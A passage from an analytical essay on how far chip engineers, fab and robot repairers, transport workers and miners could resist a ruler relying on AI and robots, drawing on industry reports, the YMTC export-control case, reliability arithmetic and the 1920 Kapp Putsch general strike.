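An AI chip begins as quartz, which refiners turn into very pure silicon. Wafer makers melt the silicon, grow it into a large crystal, and slice the crystal into discs called wafers. In the chip plant, or fab, lithography machines project the circuit pattern onto each wafer with light, and other machines etch material away or deposit new layers. Each wafer repeats these steps dozens of times and takes about three months to finish. A memory maker separately stacks memory chips into high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which feeds the processor data fast enough for AI. A packaging plant mounts the processor and the memory side by side, and test machines reject the units that don't work.

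| Step | What machines mostly do | What people mostly do |
|---|---|---|
| Materials | Refine silicon, purify gases and chemicals | Repair the refineries, investigate bad batches |
| Wafers | Grow, slice and polish the crystal | Set up furnaces, replace worn parts |
| Lithography | Align the wafer and print the pattern | Install and service the machines, trace printing errors |
| Etching and deposition | Carve and add layers, carry wafers between machines | Clean and replace parts, adjust the settings |
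| Memory | Make the memory chips and bond them into stacks | Find out why stacks fail |
| Packaging | Place and join the parts | Load materials, change over and repair the lines |
| Test | Check and sort every unit | Diagnose unfamiliar failures, repair the testers |

The people in the last column work on the machines and rarely handle a chip. Overhead rail systems have delivered wafers to the front of each machine without human help since the early 2000s, but in *Transforming semiconductor manufacturing & sustainability by automating preventative maintenance using robotics*, Dover finds little or no automation behind the machines, where maintenance happens. He is a manager at Lam Research, an American company that makes etching and deposition machines.

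Even modern fabs still need people to move materials between floors and unpack deliveries, and workers in older fabs push containers of wafers around on carts, according to Tom's Hardware's *Samsung, SK hynix, and Micron form unlikely alliance to standardize robot charging*. A ruler could quickly replace the workers who push carts.

Maintenance is harder to automate. Staff have to inspect, clean and replace parts on a schedule, before anything breaks, and then recalibrate the tool. Shim's *SEMI Releases White Paper on PM Automation* summarises a study by SEMI, the industry's trade association, which found that this work still relies heavily on manual labour. More than 97% of the packaging and transport of spare parts doesn't suit robots, so a robot that could fit a new part might still need a person to unpack and deliver the part.

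Robots have started doing the simplest of these jobs. Plant Services' *Maintenance Mindset* reports that several fabs already use Lam's Dextro, a robot arm that works alongside people and installs, tightens and cleans parts that wear out. But SEMICON Korea's *Advancing Autonomous Fabs*, the abstract of an industry talk, describes automated maintenance across the industry as isolated pilot projects.

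When a tool fails in an unexpected way, someone has to work out why. SK hynix vice president Do Seung-yong says AI has more than halved the time the company spends on jobs such as maintenance and defect analysis, according to 아시아경제's *SK하이닉스 "2030년까지 '자율형 팹' 구축"…엔비디아 플랫폼으로 'AI 두뇌' 만든다* (2026). This is the company's own claim. Even if it's true, a fab might still need half as many fault-finders, and it would depend even more on each of them.

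Installing a new tool takes the most outside help. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest patterns, and its newest model reportedly takes about 250 engineers six months to install. ASML has several thousand people in customer support worldwide. Other toolmakers, such as Lam, also send engineers to their customers. Yuan reports that Lam had nearly 1,000 employees in all of China at the end of 2020, a year in which it sold about $4.1 billion in equipment and services there. That count includes office staff, so even fewer could repair an etching tool.

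### Plans for fabs without people

The big memory makers say they will soon run fabs with almost nobody inside. Dong-Ilbo's *‘AI 공장장’이 반도체 설계-제조 총괄… 숙련공 노하우도 익힌다* (2026) reports that SK hynix wants AI to run its first fab at Yongin, in South Korea, without human intervention, and plans to open it in 2027. A month later, Do gave 2030 as the date for an autonomous fab. The two dates are compatible if Yongin opens with a normal staff and reduces it gradually. Samsung (2026) also chose 2030, but its plan is to make all its factories "AI-driven", including those that make phones, and such factories could still have workers inside.

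The companies' current work looks much less advanced than that. Samsung set up a permanent team for fab robots only in September 2026, and Korea JoongAng Daily's *Samsung forms team dedicated to developing robots for chip plants* reports that the company is still working out where robots should drive and how to store parts for them. Samsung, SK hynix and Micron have only begun to discuss a common charger for their robots. In Japan, SEMI's members have just formed groups to write standards for how maintenance robots should communicate and work safely, according to *New Standards Initiatives Kicks Off in Japan TC Chapters* (Hirabara, 2026).

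People who work in the industry expect a longer wait. In the summer of 2025, the study's organisers asked 79 staff at companies including Intel, Samsung and SK hynix how long it would take to automate maintenance. The average answer was 8.23 years, or late 2033, and about half said ten years, as 아시아경제's *반도체 업계 "자동화 8년 걸린다…공정 로봇 도입, PM 표준화부터 이뤄져야"* reports. The study attributes the delay to a lack of standards, not of technology. SEMI writes industry standards, so it has an interest in that conclusion, but the diagnosis is plausible. Each toolmaker puts parts in different places and uses different procedures, so a robot that can service one company's tool may be useless on another's.

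If the diagnosis is right, the delay could shrink quickly once a few large customers insist on common designs. Robots can also work much more easily in a fab than on a street or a storm-damaged power line, because the floor is flat and nothing moves unexpectedly. I still think the survey is more likely to be right than the press releases, at least for existing fabs, because their tools weren't designed for robots to use.

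Employers may also have reasons other than cost to automate. Samsung has built a system for sharing production data with its suppliers as a step towards an unmanned fab. The headline of TechNews' *不再讓工會罷工掐脖子，三星攜手夥伴發展無人晶圓廠架構* (2026) presents this as a way to stop union strikes from strangling the company. A company that automates to escape its union would also remove the workers' leverage over any future ruler.

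### What if every chip worker vanished?

Chip engineers have tacit knowledge, which is know-how that isn't written down in textbooks or manuals. In his debate with Cotra, Timothy Lee asks what would happen if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but the machines and textbooks remained. He thinks the rest of humanity might well need decades to restart the fabs, because the tacit knowledge would be gone. Thousands of people in Taiwan each know something very specific, such as which settings one particular machine needs to avoid a certain fault.

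Cotra replies that AI may already have learned this know-how by then, because chip companies can make money by training AI to do the work. Even if it hasn't, Cotra argues, AI may become good enough at learning to start without the know-how. It would read the textbooks, do the job badly at first, and improve by trial and error.

Some early evidence supports the first reply. SK hynix has built an AI assistant for new research engineers from its senior engineers' experience, old technical documents and troubleshooting manuals. SK hynix's parent group is also testing a system in its energy, chemical, shipbuilding and battery businesses that records what veterans do as they work. A veteran may stop production in one situation but only keep watching in another that looks identical, and the system is designed to learn what distinguishes the two. This method suits tacit knowledge because it doesn't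 require anyone to write anything down.

But records of normal production may not show how to restart a plant after everyone has left, which no veteran has had to do. The data also belongs to the company that collected it. A ruler in another country would have to buy it, steal it or persuade the company to help him. The engineers who are refusing to work for him would be unlikely to update it.

The three months that a wafer spends in the fab are a problem for Cotra's second reply. If an AI needed ten full production runs, each depending on the results of the last, they would take two and a half years however fast it could think. It could test hundreds of variations in parallel and try out single steps in days, so the delay might be much shorter. Still, a very clever AI with no experience would probably need many months, perhaps years, to learn what an experienced crew already knows.

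A chipmaker with poor know-how may still produce some working chips, though. *The Silicon Leash*, a post by dnhkng on a personal blog, compares TSMC with Samsung, which buys the same ASML machines. It puts their 2025 yields (the share of chips that work) on comparable processes at over 90% for TSMC and around 50% for Samsung. These figures are rough because chipmakers keep their yields secret, and the companies differ in process design as well as skill. Taken at face value, they mean that Samsung needs about 1.8 times as many wafers to make the same number of working chips. That might ruin a business, but a ruler with enough wafers could tolerate it.

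Lee's scenario is also harsher than a strike, because some strikers may come back for money or out of fear, and there are still retired engineers and engineers at rival companies. The scenario comes closest to reality when everyone who knows the work is abroad and stays there.

### When American engineers left YMTC

Something similar happened on a small scale in China. In October 2022 the United States banned Chinese companies from buying advanced chipmaking equipment or employing American citizens without a licence. The rules affected Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC), China's leading maker of NAND flash, the memory in storage drives.

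Within about a week, three American toolmakers, Applied Materials, KLA and Lam, had pulled their staff out of YMTC or were preparing to, according to TTNews' *US Chip Suppliers Pull Back From China's Yangtze Memory*. These engineers helped YMTC fine-tune its production. Dozens of KLA and Lam employees were leaving, according to SupplyChainBrain's *U.S. Suppliers Halt Operations at Top Chinese Memory Chip Maker*. Mezha's *American suppliers have suspended work with a major Chinese manufacturer* (2022) reported that the toolmakers stopped supporting YMTC's existing equipment and stopped installing new tools. They also stopped selling it equipment for NAND with 128 or more layers of memory cells, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chip Toolmakers Cut Off China's YMTC*.

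The break was expensive for both sides. Lam expected to lose $2 billion to $2.5 billion in revenue the following year, according to Caixin's *China Chip Gear Ban May Whack $2.5 Billion Off Lam’s Revenue* (2022). Yuan reports that by December the company was laying off Chinese employees who had worked with two memory makers, so the withdrawal wasn't limited to Americans.

YMTC's existing lines kept running. One person familiar with the company had told reporters that it could probably run some of them on stockpiled parts. Four years later, *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) estimates that YMTC's two fabs can process about 200,000 wafers a month. *China's YMTC aims to become the world's largest NAND maker* (Tom's Hardware) reports that they were running at 98% of capacity in early 2026. The company's newest chips have 294 layers, more than twice the threshold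 in the American rules. Kwon (2026), in *中 YMTC, IPO로 삼성·SK 추격 가속…낸드 출하량 세계 3위*, ranks it third in the world, with 16.5% of NAND shipments in the second quarter, though an earlier report using figures from the same research firm gave 14%.

YMTC managed this partly by adding layers with equipment it already had. It makes the memory cells and their control circuits on separate wafers and then bonds the wafers, so it can use a suitable process for each. It has also been building production lines around Chinese tools, whose makers can send their own engineers.

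YMTC's gross margin did fall to 5.45% in 2023, and the company became profitable only in 2024. It's hard to say how much the withdrawal contributed, because memory prices had collapsed and Samsung and SK hynix were losing billions too. YMTC's huge profits in 2026 reflect an AI boom that has pushed up memory prices everywhere, so the wafer and layer counts are better evidence of how well its engineers coped.

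The case is a very incomplete test of Lee's scenario. Only a few dozen specialists left, while YMTC's own workforce stayed and had years of experience with the machines. Japanese and Dutch suppliers weren't yet under similar rules, and the Chinese government was determined to help. But the case does show that visiting field engineers can't shut down a fab by leaving if it still has its own staff, some spare parts and time to find other suppliers.

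China has done worse with HBM, which matters far more for AI. No Chinese company can yet make it in volume, even though American rules have kept China from buying it from the three big producers since December 2024. CXMT, China's largest maker of the ordinary working memory that goes into HBM stacks, reportedly gets yields of only 20% to 30% on its trial production, against about 70% at SK hynix. At 25%, it would have to start 2.8 times as many stacks as SK hynix to get the same number of good ones. The Korea Times' *China's memory makers are catching up. What happens when they do?* (2026) quotes Laila Khawaja, an analyst at Gavekal Technologies, who calls the remaining technology gap "hard to close." Missing know-how is part of the reason, but CXMT also can't buy EUV machines.

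### How long would the ruler's chips last?

A ruler who gets no new chips still has the ones in his data centres. Suppose that 9% of them fail each year, which is roughly what Meta's Llama 3 run would imply if every fault in a GPU or its memory had killed the chip. By the formula used earlier for servers, 0.91ᵗ of them would still work after t years, or about 75% after three and 62% after five. This decline is much slower than the one calculated for servers because technicians are still there to repair everything else and move good chips out of broken servers, so only the dead chips are lost.

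If the ruler needs 80% of his chips, he can last about 2.4 years without replacements, or more than seven if he needs only half. He can extend this by stockpiling chips before he seizes power, since each doubling of the stock adds about seven years. The 9% annual loss rate is a guess, and it might rise as the chips age. Running them cooler and at lower load would probably slow the losses.

On these numbers, chip engineers can't stop a sudden coup, and they would have trouble defeating even a ruler who needed several years to consolidate power. Still having 62% of his old chips may not help the ruler much, though, if his rivals have been buying new ones all along. The next table assumes that he and a rival start with equal stocks, and uses two invented growth rates for the rival's stock, 50% and 100% a year.

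| Years without new chips | Ruler's chips left | Compared with a rival growing 50% a year | Compared with a rival doubling every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91% | 61% | 46% |
| 3 | 75% | 22% | 9% |
| 5 | 62% | 8% | 2% |

Nearly all of the decline in the last two columns comes from the rival's growth, not from the ruler's chips failing. Even if none of his chips failed, after five years he would have only 13% as many as the slower-growing rival and 3% as many as the faster-growing one. The comparison also leaves out that new chips are faster than old ones, so he would be even further behind.

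How much this hurts him depends on what he uses the chips for. The computing he needs to read citizens' messages doesn't depend on how much a foreign power has, but he needs more each year to defend his networks against that power's hackers or keep up with its weapons. Newer AI models often do the same work with less computing, so better software could help him, but his rivals would have that software too, and he might have driven away the people who could write his.

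So the buffer is long for a ruler who only wants to control his own population and has no serious enemies, but it could be as short as a year or two for one who faces a hostile great power.

### Engineers in other countries

Much of this workforce lives in a few places. Taiwan has most of the leading fabs and much of the advanced packaging. South Korea has the two largest makers of HBM. ASML's EUV machines come from the Netherlands, and Japanese companies supply many of the wafers, light-sensitive lithography chemicals and tools. A would-be ruler of almost any other country can't coerce these people.

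The ruler can't easily replace these engineers either. *The Silicon Leash* says that a leading fab takes three to five years to build and costs $20 billion to $40 billion, and that ASML alone relies on more than 5,000 suppliers. Even if he spent the money, he would still need people to install the tools. Chinese chipmakers have hired engineers from Taiwan and South Korea for years, and he could try the same, but the engineers' governments can make that difficult, as the United States did with its 2022 rules.

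The engineers at YMTC left because the US government changed the law and their employers called them home. The leverage that foreign engineers have over a ruler therefore belongs mostly to their governments, and a government may prefer to let its companies keep selling to him, because he is an ally or because the companies need the revenue.

Several governments would probably have to agree to refuse the ruler chips. If Taiwan refused to make them but another country sold him slightly older ones, he would fall behind more slowly. Some materials are easier to replace than the chipmaking machines. Ukraine supplied about half of the world's chip-grade neon before 2022, according to dnhkng. The Russian invasion shut down its main producers, but fabs elsewhere kept running on stockpiles and neon from other suppliers.

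Invading Taiwan wouldn't solve the problem. Even if the ruler captured the fabs intact, many of the engineers might have fled. The rest would be working under guard, and if Fenoaltea is right, they would probably do such careful work badly. The ruler would also lose the foreign companies that service the tools.

The exceptions are the countries that already have part of the industry. South Korea's president declared martial law in December 2024, and if he had succeeded, he would have had power over the engineers at Samsung and SK hynix. A ruler in Beijing would have the memory makers YMTC and CXMT and a growing number of toolmakers, though China still doesn't make HBM in volume. A ruler in Washington would control Applied Materials, KLA and Lam, on which the Taiwanese and Korean fabs depend, and the San Diego subsidiary that builds important parts of ASML's light sources. If foreign companies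 withdrew their engineers, he could threaten to do the same.

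## Robot repairers, transport workers and miners

Robots could eventually do much of the work of guards, data-centre technicians and fab maintenance staff. If people still have to repair the robots, the repairers will gain the leverage that the replaced workers had. There may not be many repairers, but a walkout would disrupt security, data centres and fabs at the same time.

### How many repairers does a fleet need?

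Imagine a ruler with 10,000 robots that each work 20 hours a day and break down once every 500 hours. Between them they work 200,000 hours a day, so 400 break down daily. If a technician needs four hours to fix one, the repairs take 1,600 hours a day, which is a full eight-hour shift for 200 people. In general,

technicians = (N × h ÷ F) × r × (1 − a) ÷ s

where N is the number of robots, h the hours each works per day, F the hours between breakdowns, r the hours per repair, a the share of repairs that robots do, and s the length of a shift. If robots did 95% of the repairs, 10 technicians would be enough. (These are the people at work on any one day. If everyone works five days a week, the ruler has to employ 280 or 14.)

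Ten technicians is probably too low, because the repairs left to people would be the hardest ones. If each took 20 hours, he would need 50 technicians. The other 380 repairs would need only 76 robots if they worked as fast as people. If the robots took four times as long, the repairs would still occupy only about 3% of the fleet.

Self-repair extends the buffer even more. Suppose all the technicians leave, nobody replaces them, and breakdowns strike at random. A robot runs for 25 days on average before breaking down, so the share still working after t days is e^(−t/25), and half the fleet is out of action after 17 days. If robots can fix 95% of breakdowns themselves, only one in 20 puts a robot out of action, and losing half the fleet takes 347 days, several times as long as the ruler would need to train ten new technicians. The repairers would therefore lose their veto well before robots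 could do every repair, provided the robots still had spare parts.

### What breaks, and how often

The most important number in the formula is F, the time between breakdowns, and humanoid makers rarely publish it. The American company Figure came close to doing so in *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW*, its account of an 11-month trial at a car plant in South Carolina. Its robot loaded more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts in over 1,250 hours of work. The forearm, which packs wiring and electronics into a tight, hot space, failed most often, so Figure redesigned the wrist electronics for the next model. But Figure doesn't count the failures, describing them only as "minimal hardware failures". It also gives its targets for accuracy and human interventions without saying how often the robot met them.

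Other makers report hours similarly. According to IIoT World, Agility Robotics' Digit robots have worked more than 65,000 hours in total at customers' sites, and the Chinese company AgiBot ran its G2 robot for 140 hours without a break on an electronics production line. If a Digit broke down once every 500 hours of work, there would have been about 130 breakdowns by now, but nobody outside the company can check how many there were.

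Makers of industrial robots, the arms that weld and lift in factories, are more forthcoming about reliability. Sickler (2019), in *The fake news about robots and their reliability*, lists claims of 40,000 to 100,000 hours between failures, though he warns that the work cells around these arms may be less reliable than users would like. A typical arm has six joints. Automation World's *Why Humanoid Robots May Be the Wrong Bet for Industrial Automation* argues that a humanoid with around 200 can't match its uptime, because with so many parts, one will often fail even if each is reliable. If each joint were as reliable as one in an arm that runs 40,000 hours between failures, a robot with 200 joints would break down every 1,200 hours (40,000 × 6 ÷ 200). Many humanoids have only a few dozen joints, and one with 50 would break down every 4,800 hours.

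As a pessimistic case, Timothy Lee imagines a robot that has to go back to the factory every week because a motor in its elbow wears out. If the robot works 20 hours a day, that is once every 140 working hours.

| Kind of robot | Hours between breakdowns | Breakdowns a day | Technicians a day | If robots do 95% of repairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaks every week | 140 | 1,429 | 714 | 36 |
| The invented fleet | 500 | 400 | 200 | 10 |
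| 200 joints, each as good as an industrial arm's | 1,200 | 167 | 83 | 4 |
| As reliable as an industrial arm | 40,000 | 5 | 2 or 3 | Fewer than 1 |

Humanoids today probably belong somewhere in the first three rows, but their customers want the last. In IEEE Spectrum's *Reality Is Ruining the Humanoid Robot Hype*, Melonie Wise of Agility explains that 99% reliability means about five hours of downtime a month, and a stopped production line can cost tens of thousands of dollars a minute. Many industrial customers therefore expect 99.99%, or about three minutes of downtime a month, which Agility has reached only in specific uses. To meet that standard with four-hour repairs and no spare, a robot would have to run for about 40,000 hours between breakdowns, the lowest figure claimed for industrial arms. A ruler could tolerate much lower reliability, especially if he kept spare robots.

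### Who fixes the robots?

People do nearly all robot repair. *Japan's first robot ambulance works the 9-1-1 lines for humanoids* (Ghoshal, 2026) describes a van that the Japanese company GMO sends to broken humanoids, with an engineer on board. The company has one van so far, which also carries a spare robot to leave with the customer. The Ukrainian site bzh.life reports that GMO had the idea after customers went without their robots for days during repairs.

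The business site Inc. Russia describes a small trade in independent robot repair in China. One of the first repairers, Zhao Xin, came from service work and taught himself by taking robot dogs apart. He says someone with no technical education can learn the basics in a month. Parts are a bigger problem than skill. Makers design the main components for a single model, don't publish wiring diagrams, and erase the markings from some chips. Independent workshops often have to look for second-hand parts.

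Waiting for repairs can keep more of a ruler's robots out of use than the repair work itself. In China, repairs take over a month at the factory and about a week at independent workshops. In the hypothetical fleet, a robot works for 25 days between breakdowns, so with a week's wait, 78% of the robots would be working at any time (25 ÷ 32). With a 30-day wait, 45% would be.

The repairs are also expensive. An independent workshop typically charges 10% to 15% of a robot's price for each repair, so ten repairs cost at least as much as a new robot. A robot that broke down every 25 days would need ten repairs in about eight months. Most of the robots in these workshops were damaged at entertainment shows, though, so an ordinary warehouse fault may cost less to fix.

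Robots have begun to look after themselves in simple ways. Boston Dynamics' Atlas can walk to a station and swap its empty battery for a full one in under three minutes, according to Infobae's *El robot humanoide que no necesita humanos* (2026). A battery lasts two to four hours, so this could keep it working nearly all day, but it still needs regular maintenance. In Fox News' *Humanoid robots work nonstop in package test*, Figure says that a faulty robot can leave the floor for maintenance while another takes over. No maker appears to have shown one robot replacing another's worn elbow in routine service. The figure set at 95% in the fleet calculation is still close to zero in practice.

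### Many more robots, but few at work

Makers are selling humanoid robots much faster than they were a year ago, though estimates vary widely. The Straits Times' *Humanoid robots draw billions in investment, but just 7,000 sales worldwide* reports the International Federation of Robotics' count of about 7,000 for 2025, which excludes consumer and military models. The research firm IDC counted about 18,000 that year. *Humanoid robot shipments top 22,000 in 1H26 as industrial use gains ground* (Yu, 2026) reports more than 22,000 for the first half of 2026. For the same period, *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (Tao and Zhang, 2026) cites an industry report that counts over 40,000 from China, or 97% of the world's shipments.

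Even by the lower 2026 figure, sales seem to have more than doubled in a year, as Cotra's extrapolation would require. But many of the robots sold in 2025 went to research institutions or to companies collecting data to train AI, and carmakers were each testing only a handful or a few dozen. Ordinary industrial robots are far more common. The International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* reports that factories installed more than 600,000 in 2025. Most of these are bolted to the floor, so they can't move around to repair each other.

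If the Chinese share is roughly right, a ruler almost anywhere outside China would depend on Chinese companies for parts. He could train a new mechanic in a month or so, but he couldn't quickly start making custom joints and motor controllers.

### Are bodies or brains holding robots back?

How suddenly repairers and other manual workers could lose their leverage depends on whether robots are held back mainly by their software or by their bodies. If the main limit is software, an improvement could make tens of thousands of existing robots useful within weeks. Better bodies would take longer, because someone has to design them and then build them.

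Rodney Brooks, who has built humanoid robots since the 1990s, argues that robots are limited by their bodies, especially their hands. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, he points out that the hairless skin of a human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, roughly 1,000 at each fingertip. After decades of work, nobody has built jointed robot fingers that are strong and durable enough for industrial use, so most robots still grip with two parallel jaws or suction cups.

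Brooks also thinks companies are collecting the wrong data. Figure and Tesla train their robots on videos of people working, which don't record what those people feel with their hands. Engineers spent a century learning to record and transmit speech and images before AI learned from that data, but they have no comparable technology for touch. He thinks profitable humanoids with even minimal dexterity are more than ten years away. He runs a company that sells wheeled warehouse robots, so he has a lot of experience with factories but also an interest in doubting humanoids.

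Brooks gives the example of a woman in a Swedish laboratory who took seven seconds to pick a match out of a box and light it. With her fingertips numbed, she fumbled badly and took four times as long, but she did light it. Brooks takes this as proof of how much touch matters. It also suggests that a good brain can compensate for poor fingertips when speed doesn't matter, though she could still feel forces in the rest of her hand. A ruler facing a walkout might settle for robots that work at a quarter of human speed.

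Lee worries more about durability. A prototype may cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two and need repairs after a few days, whereas a human body can work for decades. He suspects that Starship's delivery robots spread slowly because they took too much engineering and maintenance labour for a business with thin margins. He also expects specialised machines, with a person bringing them parts, to remain cheaper than humanoids for most tasks. The evidence from parcel sorting supports him so far. The Robot Report puts the best humanoid demonstrations at around 1,000 parcels an hour and specialised machines at 1,300 to nearly 3,000.

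Cotra thinks robots' software is the bigger obstacle, as it was for self-driving cars, and recent failures fit her view. Neely (2026), in *Automation exception logs (robotics)*, describes six AgiBot humanoids on a 24-hour shift in a Shanghai convenience store. Four finished the shift, but one couldn't manage the shelves and another walked out of the shop when it couldn't get around a full rubbish bin. Better hands wouldn't have prevented the second failure. Elon Musk also admits that Tesla's Optimus struggles to do varied tasks on its own, according to TechRadar's *'The beginning of The Matrix'*, though he says its reliability needs work too. But the software may soon improve quickly. Epoch AI's *Where autonomy works* reports that every leading company working on the hardest household and industrial tasks now starts from a general model trained on broad data, as language-model developers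 do.

Both sides are probably right about different things. A robot's brain seems to limit which jobs it can attempt today, but how long it can keep doing them before someone has to repair it seems to depend on its body. A better brain could make up for some of the body's weaknesses by diagnosing faults and handling parts gently. Lee himself suggests that cheap, reliable robots with bad hands could do most tasks if someone redesigned the world's machines with bigger knobs. A ruler could install such machines in new buildings during the renewing phase, but the power stations and factories he seized would still have small knobs.

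### Driverless trains, mines, ports and trucks

Transport is a good test of how much AI progress can achieve without better hardware, because trucks and trains are already strong and durable. Operators have automated them most on private, predictable routes.

Automation has gone furthest on trains. Paris has had a driverless metro line since 1998 and Copenhagen since 2002. In Western Australia, the mining company Rio Tinto runs driverless iron-ore trains more than two kilometres long, which supervisors watch from Perth, about 1,500 kilometres away. People still inspect and repair the track, and they have to travel to a train when something goes wrong. In May 2024, one of these trains hit stationary wagons on the line, and crews had to clear the wreckage. Most of the world's freight trains still have drivers.

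Mines have also automated driving. The Gabriela Mistral copper mine, in Chile's Atacama desert, has used driverless haul trucks since 2008, and by 2025 there were a few thousand such trucks worldwide. Each round-the-clock post takes 4.2 people, so a mine with 50 trucks would need 210 drivers. If two controllers at a time could supervise all 50 trucks, the mine would need eight or nine controllers instead. But people still prepare the blasts, grade the roads, change the tyres and operate most of the shovels that load the trucks. Underground mines are usually harder to automate because the tunnels are narrow and keep changing.

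Driverless vehicles have carried containers around a port terminal in Rotterdam since 1993. At the most automated ports, crane operators sit in an office and supervise several cranes each. Workers still have to board ships to fasten or release the rods that hold the containers in place. Most ports are much less automated.

Trucking on public roads is harder to automate. In the spring of 2025, the American company Aurora began hauling freight between Dallas and Houston with nobody in the driver's seat. A few weeks later it put an observer back in the cab at the truck manufacturer's request, though the software went on driving. Aurora planned to have hundreds of driverless trucks by the end of 2026, but the United States has about two million heavy-truck drivers. Aurora's trucks mostly drive on the motorway between depots, and people at the depots inspect, fuel and repair them.

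Small physical tasks can hold up a driverless truck. American rules require the driver of a truck stopped on the road to put out warning triangles within ten minutes, which a truck without a driver can't do. In October 2025, regulators gave Aurora a waiver that let it use flashing lights on the cab instead. But if a tyre bursts, someone still has to drive out and change it.

Unloading is one of the tasks Lee expects people to keep, but it is already partly automated. Boston Dynamics' Stretch robots have unloaded 50 million boxes and now handle about 800,000 a week, according to Robotics & Automation News' *Boston Dynamics says its Stretch robots have autonomously unloaded 50 million boxes* (2026). If a trailer holds 1,000 boxes, that is only 800 trailers a week worldwide. Stretch is also better suited to warehouses that receive stacks of boxes than to building sites that receive pipes.

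### The scattered last one percent

Lee expects machines to do 95% to 99% of many jobs while people do the rest. He mentions mining, logging, climbing telephone poles to replace fibre-optic cable and crawling under buildings to connect it. These tasks are spread across many places, so a small group of people in one place couldn't do them all. If the economy needs a resource from a mine in Chile, somebody has to be at that mine when the machines get stuck.

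As a rough illustration, suppose a country has 20,000 mines, depots, substations and other vital sites, with 50 workers each, and robots take over 99% of the work. The remaining 1% would occupy 10,000 of the original million workers. That is only one worker for every two sites, so a conveyor could jam when nobody is there to fix it. To keep one person at every site around the clock, the ruler would need 84,000 workers.

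That number depends on how long repairs can wait. If a site can stay broken for a day or two, one travelling technician might cover ten sites, and 2,000 people would be enough for the whole country. The ruler could also close the sites he needed least. So Lee's argument is strongest for work that is scattered and urgent. Much of mining isn't urgent, because a mine can lose a day's output without causing a copper shortage.

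Cotra finds it plausible that an AI civilisation with millions of robots could make do with thousands of people, while Lee thinks it would need far more, perhaps millions. Cotra guesses that today's AI depends on tens of millions. A human ruler who could import goods and put off replacing equipment would need fewer.

It is also hard to predict how long the last percent will take. Lee points out that ten years ago Waymo's self-driving software handled 99% of situations correctly, and nobody could predict how long it would take to reach 99.99%. A ruler who planned to replace his workers with robots could still need those workers for years after the robots were nearly ready.

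Scattered workers find it hard to use this leverage, because one technician at a remote site can't bring a country to a halt and thousands who never meet will struggle to coordinate. But the ruler would struggle to guard them all, because posting a police officer beside each of 20,000 technicians would take more labour than the robots had left for people to do.

### How long could the ruler do without them?

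These are rough estimates for a large country with today's level of automation, except where noted in the table. The buffer for mobile robots is the time until half the fleet has stopped, assuming each robot breaks down every 500 to 1,200 hours.

| Group | Buffer time | Minimum crew | Replacement time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mobile-robot repairers | 2 to 6 weeks, or a year or more if robots do 95% of repairs | 80 to 200 a day per 10,000 robots, or about 4 to 10 with 95% self-repair | A month for the basics, longer for difficult faults |
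| Industrial-robot repairers | Months | A few per factory | Months to 2 years |
| Truck drivers | Days for fuel and fresh food | Perhaps 200,000 in a country with 2 million | 1 to 2 months, or days with army drivers |
| Train drivers and controllers | Days to weeks | Dozens per control centre, plus drivers | 6 to 18 months |
| Dockworkers | Days to weeks | Dozens to hundreds per terminal | Days for fastening containers, months for cranes |
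| Coal miners | 1 to 3 months, from power-station stockpiles | Hundreds per large mine | Months |
| Metal miners | Months to years | Hundreds per large mine | Months, or imports |

Truck drivers have the most leverage for now, because shops and petrol stations run low within days without deliveries. But the estimate of 200,000 is based on the assumption that a tenth of the two million drivers could carry the essential food, fuel and medicine. If so, more than 1.8 million would have to stop work before essential deliveries stopped. Far fewer fuel-tanker drivers would have to stop work to have that effect, and the ruler would have more trouble replacing them because they need extra training to handle dangerous loads.

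A strike by metal miners can hardly stop a ruler in time, and he can buy ore or metal from countries whose miners are still working. Coal miners matter more in places that still get much of their electricity from coal.

Robot repairers have little leverage today, because few vital jobs depend on mobile robots. Their leverage would grow as the ruler handed more work to machines, then shrink as the machines became able to repair each other. It would be greatest if he dismissed his guards, drivers and technicians while robots still broke down every few weeks and only people could repair them. A cautious ruler would keep some of these workers until robots were more reliable or could repair each other.

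## What happened when essential workers withdrew

The buffer and replacement times estimated so far come from training courses, stockpiles and a fair amount of guesswork, but strikes provide observed times. Six large withdrawals of labour in the past century come close to natural experiments, which are events that no researcher arranged but that still let people compare outcomes. Those in power fell in Germany, Northern Ireland and Iran, but stayed in Venezuela, the United States and Myanmar.

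### Berlin without light or officials

On 13 March 1920, about 5,000 soldiers of the Ehrhardt Brigade marched into Berlin and occupied ministries, newspaper offices and road junctions. The government had ordered the brigade to disband under the Treaty of Versailles (Schneider, *Der Generalstreik gegen den Kapp-Lüttwitz-Putsch im März 1920*, 2021). General Walther von Lüttwitz had ordered the march, and Wolfgang Kapp, an official from East Prussia, declared himself chancellor. The commanders of the regular troops in Berlin refused to protect the elected government, because German soldiers would not shoot at German soldiers. The president and most of the ministers fled.

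A small force had acted while the rest of the army stood aside, as Davidson fears could happen in a coup. But the fleeing ministers left behind a call for a general strike, which the main unions joined that afternoon. By Monday 12 million people across Germany had stopped work. Trains and trams stopped, nobody connected telephone calls or delivered the post, and Berlin's electricity, gas and water failed, according to German History in Documents and Images' *The Kapp-Lüttwitz Putsch*.

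Kapp offered the unions a share in his government. When their leader, Carl Legien, refused, Kapp threatened to have strike leaders and pickets shot, and in several places his soldiers did fire on strikers. The strike continued, and Kapp gave up on 17 March, the third day of the nationwide stoppage.

Officials had also refused to work for Kapp. In *Arnold Brecht on the Kapp Putsch in 1920*, Brecht (1966) describes how he left the Chancellery, where he was a senior civil servant, with its metal stamps in his overcoat. He remembered how unconvincing the decrees of the 1918 revolution had looked without an official stamp. Most top ministry officials stayed loyal to the elected government, though many officials in the eastern provinces did not. The central bank refused to release money to pay the rebel soldiers.

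Historians disagree about whether the strike or the officials' refusal did more to defeat the putsch. According to Czitrich-Stahl and Holze's *Die Einheit der Arbeiterbewegung rettete die junge Republik*, a literature review in a left-wing journal, West German scholars long followed Johannes Erger, who argued in 1967 that the officials had defeated the putsch and that the strike alone would have been too weak. East German historians credited the Communist Party, which Czitrich-Stahl and Holze consider far too small to have done it. Brecht gives equal weight to the workers, the officials and the shallowness of the plot. Because the strike and the officials' refusal happened in the same few days, archival work will not fully separate their effects.

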